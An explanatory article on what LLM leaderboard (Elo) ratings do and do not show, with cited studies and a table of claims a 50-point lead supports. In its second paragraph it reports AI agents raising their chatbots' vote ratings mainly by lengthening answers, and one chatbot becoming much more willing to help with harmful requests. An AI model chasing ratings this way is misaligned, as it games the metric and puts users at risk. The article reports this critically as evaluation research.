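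In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Siqi Liu and co-authors simulated developers who repeatedly kept whichever changes raised their ratings most. With Elo ratings, the models concentrated on the skills that most prompts called for and neglected the others. Progress was more balanced with ratings based on an equilibrium, which don't reward a skill more because many similar prompts test it. Real developers have goals besides ratings, so the simulation identifies an incentive but doesn't show how strongly it influences them.

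Huang and colleagues tried something similar with real models in the second part of the *RSI Arena* study. They gave each of the ten AI agents the votes on its chatbot and three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten chatbots moved closer to NVIDIA's in the style-adjusted ratings. Their benchmark results changed little, and the changes were unrelated to the gains in votes. The chatbot that gained most went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's to 35, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Some of that gain may have been deserved, since 61 tokens is too short for many questions. Another chatbot became much more willing to help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of this rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

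### What a 50-point lead supports

The two GPT-4 versions of 2023 were 49 points apart, which predicts a score of 57% for the higher-rated version, counting each tie as half a win. If 35% of votes are ties, the higher-rated version wins about 39% of votes and loses about 26%. A visitor who tried both on a few prompts could easily prefer the lower-rated one.

Those votes record which answer people liked, and people often can't tell whether an answer is correct. In the first part of the *RSI Arena* study, the chatbot with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition with known answers, ranked eighth of ten in the votes. Overall, votes and benchmark results agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73. A rating is therefore some evidence of ability, but a claim about accuracy needs a test with an answer key.

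| Statement about a model with a 50-point lead | Does the lead support it? |
|---|---|
| Arena's voters preferred its answers overall | Yes, if both scores come from the same table and the intervals don't overlap |
| It will get about 57% of the votes against the other model | Roughly, counting ties as half and, with style control, for answers of similar length and formatting |
| If the two are versions of one model, it will win 57% of the votes that aren't ties | Probably too low; about 60% is a better estimate |
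| It is right more often | No, because voters don't check answers against a key |
| It is better for a particular job | No, because the rating averages over whatever visitors ask |
| The other model has got worse, because it used to be level | No, because the voters, prompts, opponents or method may have changed |
| It is as far ahead as a model with a 50-point lead on the image leaderboard | Only in expected votes, because the two leaderboards measure different skills |
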